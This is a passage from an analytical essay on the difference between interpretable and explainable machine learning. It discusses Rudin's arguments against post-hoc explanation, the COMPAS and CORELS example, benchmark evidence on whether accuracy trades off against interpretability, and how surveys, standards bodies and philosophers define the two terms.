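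Rudin thinks something similar happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. If its scores follow a curve as people get older, a straight line fits them badly, and race may make up for part of the error because it is correlated with age.

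Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel had already argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica's analysis was faulty and did not show racial bias. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to isolate the effect of age and found it unlikely that COMPAS depends heavily on proxies for race. But outsiders cannot check this because the COMPAS formula is secret. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues still called its dependence on race unclear.

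Two findings about criminal history also seem to conflict. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) notes that a few features, particularly age and the number of earlier offences, are enough to predict COMPAS scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker found it unlikely that COMPAS depends heavily on criminal history. Both could be correct, since a feature can help predict a score without being part of its formula. This is good evidence for Rudin's warning that a successful imitation of a model doesn't reveal which features the model uses.

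She suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. Under this proposal, the lender could write that the network tends to assign higher risk to people with high debts, but not that it refused the applicant because of her debts.

### Whether a simplification has to be false

A defender of post-hoc explanation could reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Rudin's own article contains an example, a hypothetical credit model that refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions. One condition might be a recent missed payment together with a high percentage of accounts in arrears. If an applicant meets it, the lender can show her only that condition. This explanation leaves out most of the model but is completely true, because meeting that one condition is enough for a refusal.

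This example shows that a partial explanation can be faithful, but the lender takes it directly from a transparent model. Counterfactual explanations can also be partial and faithful when the model is a black box. The statement that the applicant would have got her loan if she had missed no payments is true of the invented network, but it doesn't imitate the network. Rudin argues that explanations must be wrong, but her definition of an explanation excludes counterfactuals.

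She also objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change in an applicant's data may not be the easiest to make. One person might find it easier to save money and another to find a better-paid job, and lenders rarely know which. The difficulty can also change while the applicant is trying to follow the advice. These are good reasons to doubt that one counterfactual is enough, but they do not show that the counterfactual is false.

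Even a surrogate can be described truthfully. The lender could accurately say that the linear loan model's output is within 0.13 of the network's for all eight applications, but it would be misleading to present the model's coefficients as the network's reasons. Rudin's proposal to rename such explanations rests on the same distinction, since a statement can correctly describe a trend and still be false as a reason. Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" is therefore too broad for post-hoc explanation in general, but it is sound for surrogates presented as the reasons for a decision.

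An explanation can also be true but give too little information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so neither explains why a network would choose one label over the other. Rudin and colleagues compare saliency maps to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on the roof and the backyard, without saying how.

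Rudin accepts that explaining a black box can expose a serious flaw. She describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of X-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model, or "even an explainable model", would have made this obvious. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the same benefit with huskies and snow.

### COMPAS and a three-rule list

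Rudin's best-known evidence that courts do not need COMPAS is a short list of rules. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
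4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS solves a special case of Rudin's formula, in which the loss is the share of wrong predictions and the penalty is the number of rules. It uses mathematical proofs to rule out most possible lists without testing them, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. According to Rudin, COMPAS and the list have similar rates of true and false positives and true and false negatives on these data. COMPAS requires a paid licence and uses more than 130 factors by her count, while the list is free and uses three.

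The list also makes mistakes easier to avoid. Rudin notes that if people who fill in COMPAS questionnaires get 1 percent of the answers wrong, more than half of the questionnaires will contain an error. For 130 independent answers, the chance of at least one error is 73 percent, compared with 3 percent for the list's three factors. A judge who reads the list can also see that it ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores this too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

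*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) notes that COMPAS calculates its scores from only a subset of its 137 inputs. The difference in size is therefore smaller than it seems. An error in an answer that the risk score does not use cannot change that score.

More importantly, COMPAS differs from the black boxes that most researchers try to explain. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin writes that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published the model. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that courts don't need a secret model, but it doesn't test whether they would lose accuracy by giving up a complicated one. Rudin cites other studies that are more relevant to that question, which found standard and interpretable machine-learning methods about equally accurate at predicting several types of further offence.

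Rudin draws two possible rules from this case. The stronger would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Both rules need separate terms, because otherwise a company could submit a black box with added explanations as the interpretable alternative. The stronger rule's practical effect depends on how often an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

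### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily less interpretable, and her main example is DARPA's chart of that trade-off. She objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep-learning model. DARPA had labelled the chart's explainability ratings "notional", but it still based the program on the trade-off.

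She also objects that the chart seems to show a single test on a fixed dataset, whereas real projects go through several rounds. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again, and its most accurate models were sparse. The argument is plausible, but it rests on her own account of one project. The X-ray example suggests that a team could also find some data errors by explaining a black box.

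FICO's 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge provided a more direct test. It told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which computes a separate contribution from each feature or group of features and adds them up. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. Her team won a special prize.

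Rudin uses Leo Breiman's idea of the Rashomon effect to explain why accurate interpretable models might be common. Any dataset is finite, so many different models may fit it almost equally well. Breiman named this effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Rudin suspects that this set is often large, because very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. A large and varied set probably includes some models that simpler models could approximate well, and those simpler models may be accurate enough to belong to the set too.

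This is a good reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin presents it as a theory, and it doesn't predict how simple the simplest accurate model will be. It explains why Rudin and colleagues expect surrogates to lose accuracy when transparent models need not. A surrogate has to copy one black box, while a transparent model can be any member of the set.

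Craven and Shavlik's results from the 1990s seem to contradict this. On their heart-disease data, the tree that TREPAN fitted to a network was much more accurate than a C4.5 tree grown directly from the data. Rudin would blame the algorithm. C4.5 and CART, Breiman and colleagues' method from 1984, are greedy, which means that they choose the best-looking question at each step and never go back to correct a bad choice. GOSDT, a newer algorithm, instead searches for the tree with the best balance between accuracy and number of leaves, the end points where a tree gives its answers. Rudin and colleagues compare CART and GOSDT on Monk 2, a classic test dataset:

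| | CART | GOSDT |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 16 | 9 |
| Accuracy on training data | 75.74% | 81.07% |
| Accuracy on test data | 69.44% | 73.15% |

On Monk 2, the smaller tree is also more accurate, so CART's result underestimates what a readable tree can do. But one dataset is not much evidence. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested seven interpretable classification methods on 79 datasets. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary greedy trees but slightly less accurate, and they took about 100 times as long to train. This suggests that GOSDT generally produces smaller trees, but not more accurate ones. Neither comparison includes a black-box model.

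### Comparisons on tabular data

Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They conceded that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially for extremely small models. Since they often use sparsity to measure interpretability in tabular data, their position depends on how large a model can get before people stop understanding it.

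Many earlier comparisons support them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's 2006 finding that simple models often achieve over 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

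Other results are mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 classification tasks in drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but by a limited margin. The gap can vary widely between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores from 0 to 1 on seven datasets for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and for two readable models, logistic regression and a single decision tree. The better readable model scored 0.015 below XGBoost on two datasets and 0.19 below it on another.

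The strongest evidence against Rudin's position on tabular data comes from tabular foundation models, a newer kind of neural network trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table with some known answers, such a model predicts the missing ones without further training. These models now lead TabArena, a public benchmark built from 51 carefully chosen datasets (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025).

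TabArena uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000, and a model with a 400-point lead should win about ten times as often as it loses. The table shows some of the ratings from *TabAbax*, which Cheng, Gao and colleagues published at the end of October 2026. The last column estimates the average share of a model's error that would disappear if the best method for each dataset replaced it.

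| Model | Type | Elo rating | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Weighted sum of features | 988 | 33.8% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | Combination of many trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| Mitra-v2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,761 | 8.4% |

Based on these ratings, the additive model should lose to LightGBM on about 71 percent of datasets and to Mitra-v2 on about 95 percent. Another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, has a higher rating still, at 1,957. The 2021 claim by Rudin and colleagues that neural networks generally have no advantage on tabular data is no longer true.

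The size of the advantage also matters, and Elo ratings do not measure it because they are based on wins rather than margins. The additive model's avoidable error is only slightly higher than LightGBM's, which suggests that many of its defeats are narrow. The gap to Mitra-v2 is larger and might well matter to a bank or hospital. But these error figures are averages, and Rudin's weaker rule would require a particular lender to find out whether an additive model would be worse for its own use.

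TabArena also leaves out data that change over time, where problems with a black box may be hardest to notice. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model under such conditions by removing a region from each dataset, training on the rest and testing on the missing region. Compared with an ordinary test, the additive model's accuracy fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets. The researchers excluded 18 other datasets, mostly because both models failed on them, and included no foundation models.

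The same additive model did well on 300 ordinary datasets, ranking 11th of 29 methods for predicting numbers and 7th of 32 for classification. But it has a separate term for every feature and every pair of features. With 20 features, a reader would have to study 20 curves and 190 surfaces, one for each pair. Each may be clear, but few people could keep the whole model in mind.

### Images and text

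Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage over other methods for images, sound and text. A single pixel or word means little by itself, so a short list of rules based on such inputs would not be useful. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise describes deep networks as generally the best models wherever data is plentiful.

Rudin proposes making the networks themselves interpretable. She and her colleagues developed an image classifier that learns typical parts of each category, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it compares parts of the image with these prototypes and adds up the similarities. The comparisons are part of the model's computation, so they are not post-hoc. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes her team derived them from.

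This is good evidence that designers can make an image classifier more understandable with little loss of accuracy, but the result is not transparent in the way a rule list is. A user can see that the network scored the bird's head as similar to a prototype. But the earlier layers that calculate the similarity are an ordinary neural network, so the user can't follow why one pair of heads scored higher than another. By Rudin and colleagues' distinction, the model is only partially interpretable.

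They go further and argue that an interpretable robotic surgeon would probably be as good as a black-box one, because interpretable networks can solve even the hardest image benchmarks. This is speculative, since surgery involves much more than classifying images. The case is weaker still for text, where no rule list or additive model comes close to large language models at translating, summarising or answering questions. Anyone who wants to understand these systems today has to study or explain a neural network.

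### How "explainable" became narrower

Rudin and colleagues also make a historical argument for separate terms. They state that interpretable machine learning "is not a subset of XAI", a term they date to about 2016 and trace to work on approximating black boxes, such as Craven and Shavlik's.

Van Lent and colleagues coined the name "explainable AI" in 2004 for a game whose explanations involved no approximation, but it started to become popular around 2016. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues searched a publications database for their 2019 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They found a long-standing interest in interpretable models, while interest in techniques for explaining AI models spread through the research community only from 2017.

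DARPA's strategies are harder to reconcile with Rudin and colleagues' account. Only one of them, model induction, approximated a black box. DARPA's first example of an interpretable model was a method Rudin had helped to create, so her own work was part of explainable AI as DARPA used the term. Rudin and colleagues are right that interpretable machine learning has a longer history, but an older field can still belong to a newer, wider category. Their statement is better understood as a proposal for how to use the words than as a description of how DARPA used them.

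The narrower meaning existed before Rudin's article, though more in practice than in formal definitions. Most of DARPA's teams worked on explaining neural networks. FICO's 2018 challenge, which had "explainable" in its name, asked entrants for a black box. Lipton and Miller had used the noun "explanation" for post-hoc methods, although both preferred a broad sense of "interpretability".

Surveys from the period were less consistent. Biran and Cotton's 2017 survey, written for a workshop on explainable AI, covered both interpretable models and the justification of predictions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues came closer to Rudin's usage in 2019, associating explainability with techniques that make a non-interpretable model explainable and writing that interpretability comes from a model's design. Yet they also called explainability the broader concept and included transparent models in their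 survey. Rudin complained in 2019 that she had found no recent review that recognised the "chasm" between the two ideas, and if she was right, she can't have taken the distinction from the surveys.

Later researchers have often credited Rudin with the distinction. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites her article when it states that the literature "typically distinguishes" inherently interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. Lipton, however, had separated transparency from post-hoc explanation three years before Rudin's article. Billa and colleagues contrast intrinsic interpretability with post-hoc explainability, and note that people often call the latter XAI. Teaching slides from appliedAI, a German organisation, call the difference between interpretable and explainable machine learning "a fundamental distinction" and define the two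 much as Rudin does.

These examples suggest that Rudin described an existing habit and helped turn it into a definition. Her proposal to rename explanations was less successful, and her own wording may be partly responsible. She wanted people to stop calling approximations explanations, but throughout her article she called the work she was criticising "explainable machine learning". Readers who accepted her argument learned to use "explainable" for those methods.

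The wider meaning has survived as well. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025) includes rule sets, decision trees and linear models in its survey of the field, and repeats the claim that more accurate models tend to be less interpretable. People can read the additive model in the TabArena ratings directly, and its developers named it the Explainable Boosting Machine.

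## How surveys and standards define the two words

Reviewers and official bodies have been trying to settle the meanings of "interpretability" and "explainability" since at least 2018. Most agree that researchers mix up the two words, but they disagree about how the meanings differ.

### Definitions in surveys

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, judge explanations by two standards. Interpretability means describing how a system works in a way people can understand, and completeness means describing it accurately. The two standards conflict. A full list of the loan network's weights is complete, but nobody could follow it, while "your debts were too high" is easy to follow but leaves almost everything out. *Explain To Decide* summarises their argument as saying that people need explainability as well as interpretability before they can trust a black box. Explainability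 includes a summary of the reasons for the system's behaviour.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues complained in 2019 of an "interchangeable misuse" of the two words. They defined interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to a human observer. They defined explainability as an active characteristic, covering any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. By these definitions, the lender's three rules are interpretable even if the lender never shows them to anyone, whereas an explainable system has to produce something for its audience.

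Their survey does not keep to this distinction. A few lines later, its glossary defines interpretability as the ability to explain something or give its meaning in understandable terms, and an ability to explain sounds active. The wording is nearly that of Doshi-Velez and Kim. The glossary also ties explainability to an interface that is both understandable and an accurate proxy for the decision maker, which describes a good surrogate. The next subsection instead defines explainability as the details and reasons a model gives a certain audience to make its functioning clear. The survey's introduction refers ahead to this last definition twice, once as a new definition of explainability and once as one of interpretability.

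Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) distinguished the two words more sharply in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey of networks that process linked data such as molecules. They call a model interpretable if the model itself provides interpretations that people can understand, as a decision tree does. An explainable model is still a black box, but post-hoc methods may help people understand its predictions. These definitions are close to Rudin's usage and imply that a decision tree is not explainable.

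Montavon and colleagues, as described in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), define interpretation as translating an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a form people can understand. They define explanation as identifying the factors behind a single decision. For example, a picture of what a network treats as a typical wolf would be an interpretation, and a map highlighting the snow that influenced its decision about one photograph would be an explanation.

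Saeed and Omlin (2021) reviewed earlier surveys of explainable AI and found no agreement on how to define either word. They quoted three conflicting definitions and added their own, which they admitted was not ideal. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, equates the words to avoid excluding work that uses different terminology. This is sensible for a literature search but doesn't help someone writing a contract or a regulation.

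### Definitions from official bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published three documents that use the words in two different ways. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) uses "explainable AI" as the wider term, as DARPA did. The term covers both post-hoc explanations and "self-interpretable" models, which people can read directly. The first principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. An explanation can satisfy this principle even if it is wrong or unintelligible. The other three principles require that the intended audience understands the explanation, that the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output, and that the system operates only within the limits of its knowledge.

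By contrast, Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the two words name distinct requirements. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. Broniatowski also co-wrote the four principles. NIST adopted his distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) adds that explainability can show how a system made a decision, and interpretability can show why. NIST is now revising the framework.

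*Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, lists what "interpretable" and "explainable" imply in research, public and policy debates. It does the same for "transparent", "justifiable" and "contestable".

Two committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish joint standards, have defined the words. The software engineering committee's report on testing AI systems, TR 29119-11, gives each word its own definition (ISO/IEC, 2020). The AI committee later published TS 6254, a specification devoted to the subject, which uses "explainability" as an umbrella term (ISO/IEC, 2025). The committee acknowledged that "some circles" call the same concept interpretability, but chose not to distinguish the two words because it wanted to help organisations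 comply with legal requirements whichever word a law uses.

The specification does define a narrower property, "intrinsic interpretability", for models that people can read. According to a note, a structure with millions of parameters does not usually qualify, even if people can access all of them. The committee also split "black box" into two terms: a "closed box", whose outputs are all that a program can access, and an "opaque box", which lacks intrinsic interpretability.

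| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Gilpin and colleagues | Describing how a system works in a way people can understand | Summarising the reasons for a model's behaviour so that people can trust it |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Passive: the level at which a model makes sense to a person | Active: any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions |
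| Yuan and colleagues | The model itself provides understandable interpretations | The model is still a black box, but post-hoc methods may make its predictions understandable |
| Phillips and colleagues | People can read the model directly ("self-interpretable") | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes |
| Broniatowski | Relating an output to the system's purpose and the user's goals and values | Accurately describing the mechanism that led to an output |
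| NIST framework | The meaning of a system's output in the context of its designed purpose | A representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation |
| The Royal Society | "some sense of understanding how the technology works" | A wider range of users can understand "why or how" the system reached a conclusion |
| ISO/IEC (2020) | Level of understanding of how the underlying technology works | Level of understanding of how the system came up with a given result |
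| ISO/IEC (2025) | Intrinsic interpretability: the model holds its decision process in an intelligible way | The system enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour |

### Whether NIST and the Royal Society swapped the words

NIST links how a system works to explainability, but the Royal Society and the 2020 ISO/IEC report link it to interpretability. A software tester who follows the ISO/IEC report and a risk manager who follows NIST's framework could therefore both ask for an "interpretable" system and expect different things.

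The Royal Society uses "interpretable" and NIST uses "explainable" to describe understanding how a system works, but their definitions are not otherwise reversed. The Royal Society separates understanding the technology from understanding a particular conclusion, and associates the second with a wider audience, while NIST separates a system's mechanism from the meaning of its output. The Royal Society's "explainable" covers both why and how a system reached a conclusion, so it overlaps with both of NIST's terms.

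The two bodies also had different aims. NIST was telling organisations what to look for, whereas the Royal Society was reporting usage, which it called inconsistent. In the same briefing, the Royal Society argues for "explainable AI" by listing reasons why "interpretability" might be desirable. XAI Tutorials, a later online course, presents the Royal Society's two phrases as definitions. It then restates them as a contrast between "glass-box" models that people can inspect and black boxes that need explaining. The briefing's wording doesn't support that contrast.

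NIST's definitions come from fuzzy-trace theory in psychology. The theory holds that people store information in several forms at once, including a detailed "verbatim" form and a simple "gist" that captures its meaning, and that they prefer to decide using the least precise form that still makes a meaningful distinction. Broniatowski illustrates the difference with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

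In another of his examples, a system advises a doctor not to prescribe antibiotics for a patient with a sore throat. The explanation, which an engineer would need to look for a bug, lists the model's coefficients and the patient's symptoms and shows that they add up to a 5 to 10 percent chance of a bacterial illness. The interpretation, which a doctor needs to make a decision, is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects and could harm other people by promoting resistance.

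Broniatowski's usage almost reverses Rudin's. If a clerk puts an applicant's figures into a logistic regression and works out the answer, Broniatowski would say the clerk has an explanation, while Rudin would say the model is interpretable. Broniatowski quotes Rudin's definitions but objects that such definitions treat interpretability and explainability as properties of the model alone, when they also depend on the user.

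His distinction captures a real difference between what engineers and users need, but it is hard to apply to ordinary reasons. In his example of a rejected tenant, the interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because of a missing rental history. The explanation a person might give cites the same fact: "Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history." "Why" and "how" do not distinguish interpretation from explanation either, since an applicant who asks why the lender refused her may want to know which rule it applied.

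Broniatowski cited only preliminary data for treating interpretation and explanation as separate mental processes. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues set out to measure the two properties with psychological tests. If people's scores for the two properties varied independently, NIST would have a much better reason to keep both words.

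Other sources also disagree about which word refers to a model's internal workings. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) associates explainability with a model's internal logic, as NIST does, and interpretability with cause and effect between inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act likewise applies "interpret" to a system's output. But in interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. In one section, *Explain To Decide* reports Gilpin and colleagues' view that interpretability describes a system's workings, then concludes that explainability concerns internal procedures.

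### Three lenders under four definitions

Suppose three lenders use different systems. The first has a small decision tree that encodes the three loan rules. The second has the neural network and sends applicants letters based on a LIME surrogate. The third has a similar network, but its engineers worked out after training what many of its neurons respond to and gave those neurons labels such as "heavy debts" and "unstable employment".

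The table applies four of the definitions as literally as possible. For Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, it uses the contrast between passive and active characteristics.

| System | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | NIST framework | ISO/IEC (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Interpretable | Interpretable | Both | Both |
| Network with a LIME surrogate | Explainable | Explainable | Interpretable | Explainable |
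| Network with labelled neurons | Partly interpretable | Explainable | Partly explainable | Explainable, at least to engineers |

The decision tree does nothing to clarify its workings and is not a black box, so it isn't explainable under the first two definitions. Under NIST's definitions, it is explainable because it shows its own mechanism, and interpretable to anyone who knows why debts matter to a lender. The tree also meets ISO/IEC's definition, which requires only that people can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour.

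Under NIST's definitions, the second lender's system is interpretable but not explainable. LIME's coefficients do not represent the network's mechanism, so they fail NIST's test of explainability. But the letter gives the applicant a supposed reason for her score in familiar terms, and NIST's framework recommends describing why a system made a prediction as a way to address risks to interpretability. This reading is debatable, especially since Phillips and colleagues list LIME among the algorithms for explainable AI. If it is right, a bank whose regulator demanded an "interpretable" model could keep its neural network under NIST's definition but not under the others.

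ISO/IEC's definition is also easy for the second lender to meet, but for a different reason. The specification allows the reasons for a system's behaviour to be either rationales or justifications. A rationale is what the system based its decision on, while a justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part. The committee also notes that an explanation for end users can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. The letter could therefore count as an explanation even if it described the network's reasoning wrongly.

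The labelled network is the hardest to classify. The labels reveal part of its computation, but an applicant would learn little from them unless someone told her which neurons mattered in her case. Under Yuan and colleagues' definition, the classification may also depend on how the network was developed. Because the engineers added the labels after training, the network is a black box with a post-hoc explanation. If they had trained it to use those concepts from the start, it could count as interpretable, even if its weights were exactly the same.

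### Explaining to someone and interpreting for oneself

Some definitions use "explain" for what a system or its developers do for an audience and "interpret" for what the audience does, instead of sorting models. ISO/IEC defines an explanation as the result of expressing a reason in a way people can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a person understanding it. A clerk who reads the three rules can interpret them without anyone explaining them.

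*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) defines explainability as how well a system can clarify the cause of its decisions. It defines interpretability as how much a particular person gains from, and can use, those explanations and the system's transparency. By this definition, the labelled network could be highly interpretable to the lender's engineers but barely interpretable to an applicant. *GFGE* (2026) defines the terms similarly and states that its definitions assign roles to acts, "not disjoint labels to AI systems".

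This is a natural way to use the two verbs, and it avoids having to decide which word fits each lender. But a regulator who wants models people can read would still need a name for them, which is presumably why ISO/IEC's committee also defined intrinsic interpretability.

### The 2026 review of definitions

Pieri, Baryannis and Papadakis, in *Formalising Explainability and Interpretability* (2026), systematically reviewed published definitions. They broke each definition into semantic units (small pieces of content) and grouped the recurring ones under four entities: the AI system, the human user, the interaction between them, and the context. The AI system group, for example, covers its design, inference process, output and data. The inference process includes "inner working" and "input output mapping".

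The NIST and Royal Society definitions can illustrate such an analysis. NIST's definition of explainability breaks down into a representation, mechanisms and a system's operation. The Royal Society's definition of "interpretable" breaks down into understanding, how something works and the technology. "Mechanisms" and "how something works" both belong under inner working, so the two definitions share a unit even though they define different words.

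Pieri and colleagues also compared definitions on dimensions such as how formal, measurable and specific they are, and how much they depend on the user, domain or context. They concluded that the literature does not cleanly separate the two concepts, and that the two are better understood as overlapping regions of a larger conceptual space.

This is good evidence about how the words are used, and it means readers have to check how each paper defines them. It is weaker evidence about whether there are two different things to name. If half of all sailors used "port" for the right side of a ship and the other half used it for the left, a review of their definitions would find that "port" and "starboard" overlap completely, even though a ship has two distinct sides. Yuan and colleagues distinguish the two words clearly, and so does NIST, but pooling their definitions obscures both distinctions.

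### Two philosophical accounts

The philosopher Maya Krishnan would drop the concept of interpretability. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that the word and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as a small number of rules, captures what they are supposed to mean.

Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. In Krishnan's view, researchers who treat interpretability as the goal overlook other ways to achieve these ends. For instance, the lender could check whether its network discriminates by comparing refusals and defaults across groups of applicants, without examining the network's weights.

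Her advice to name the goal is sound and would have made many of the definitions above more useful. But testing for known goals works only if people know what to test for, and developers may not anticipate errors like the pneumonia model's low risk ratings for asthma patients. Some goals also require an account of the decision itself. CK, the Austrian customer, could not learn from statistics about groups how the agency had used her data. Krishnan could answer that discovering unforeseen errors and contesting decisions are further goals. That would be a fair reason to drop the word, but not the methods that people group under it.

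Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher keep both words but change how they relate. In *What is Interpretability?* (2021), they argue that neural networks are already explainable, because standard philosophical accounts of scientific explanation apply to them as they do to anything else. On one such account, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts. The lender's engineers can derive the applicant's score of 0.70 from the network's weights and her data. The derivation is far too long for anyone to follow, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that it is still an explanation despite its complexity.

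On their account, people interpret an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. An interpretation can cover the whole model or a single decision, and it can preserve the original explanation's structure or only approximate it. For example, redrawing the three rules as a decision tree preserves the structure, while replacing the network's arithmetic with three coefficients approximates it, and only near one application.

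This account gives faithfulness a clear meaning, namely how well an interpretation matches the explanation it came from. But LIME fits the account awkwardly because it works only from inputs and outputs, so it does not begin with the explanation it is supposed to simplify. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (2025) reverses the order by treating explanations as interpretations of evidence, which suits LIME better.

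A second objection is that a derivation nobody can follow explains nothing to anyone. Miller had made a similar point about chains of causes, and the CJEU about complex formulas in CK's case. Erasmus and colleagues can reply that the formula does explain her score but that she lacks understanding, which they treat separately. The reply is consistent, but the practical problem then becomes one of understanding instead of explanation. Under their definitions, a law that required only an "explainable" model would rule out no neural network.

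## Whether explained black boxes and transparent models differ in kind

If the lender's three rules and its explained neural network differ in kind, two words for them are useful, even if people use the words inconsistently. If they differ only in degree, one word and a scale would be enough. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. One holds that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and the other that people can also explain black boxes, although this may be very hard.

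### Four questions behind two words

The two words run together four questions:

1. When do people gain their understanding: through the model's design, or after training?
2. What do they understand: the whole model, or one decision?
3. Who is supposed to understand it?
4. Is the account faithful to what the model computes?

"Interpretable" usually suggests a whole model that is readable by design and therefore faithful, while "explainable" usually suggests an account of one decision, produced after training and possibly unfaithful. But whether an account covers the whole model, whether it is built in, and whether it is faithful can vary independently.

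Some networks that process text have attention weights as part of their design, while a saliency method marks the important words after training. Both point to words behind a single decision, and both can be unfaithful. Madsen and colleagues explain that in older networks with attention, an unreadable earlier part may already have mixed information from several words into each position, so a high weight at the position of "not" doesn't prove that the word "not" mattered.

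A clerk may be able to follow one application through a large decision tree but not to keep the whole tree in mind. The tree is equally faithful and equally a matter of design in both cases.

Whether a model is transparent depends on who examines it. A lender's statistician can see from the weights of a logistic regression exactly how the model scored an applicant, but most applicants can learn nothing from the weights. The CJEU relied on this difference when it held that a complex formula is not an intelligible explanation.

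The lender with the neural network could write to the applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had missed no payments, or that it refused her because her job is new. Both letters explain one decision after the network has been trained, and both are easy to read, but only the one about missed payments is faithful to the network. If she had been in her job for longer, the network's output would still have been 0.64, well above the limit of 0.50, and the lender would still have refused her.

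Even the distinction between designing a model to be explainable and explaining it afterward is not always clear. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) describes a way to train a black box so that post-hoc explanations fit it better. In an experiment, people using such explanations needed an average of 8.00 steps to complete a task with this model, compared with 11.45 with an ordinary one. The developers planned for the explanations from the start, but a separate method still produced them after training.

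Faithfulness is the main reason to prefer a transparent model. Rudin argued that a surrogate model must be wrong somewhere. Researchers have since tested how wrong post-hoc explanations are in practice.

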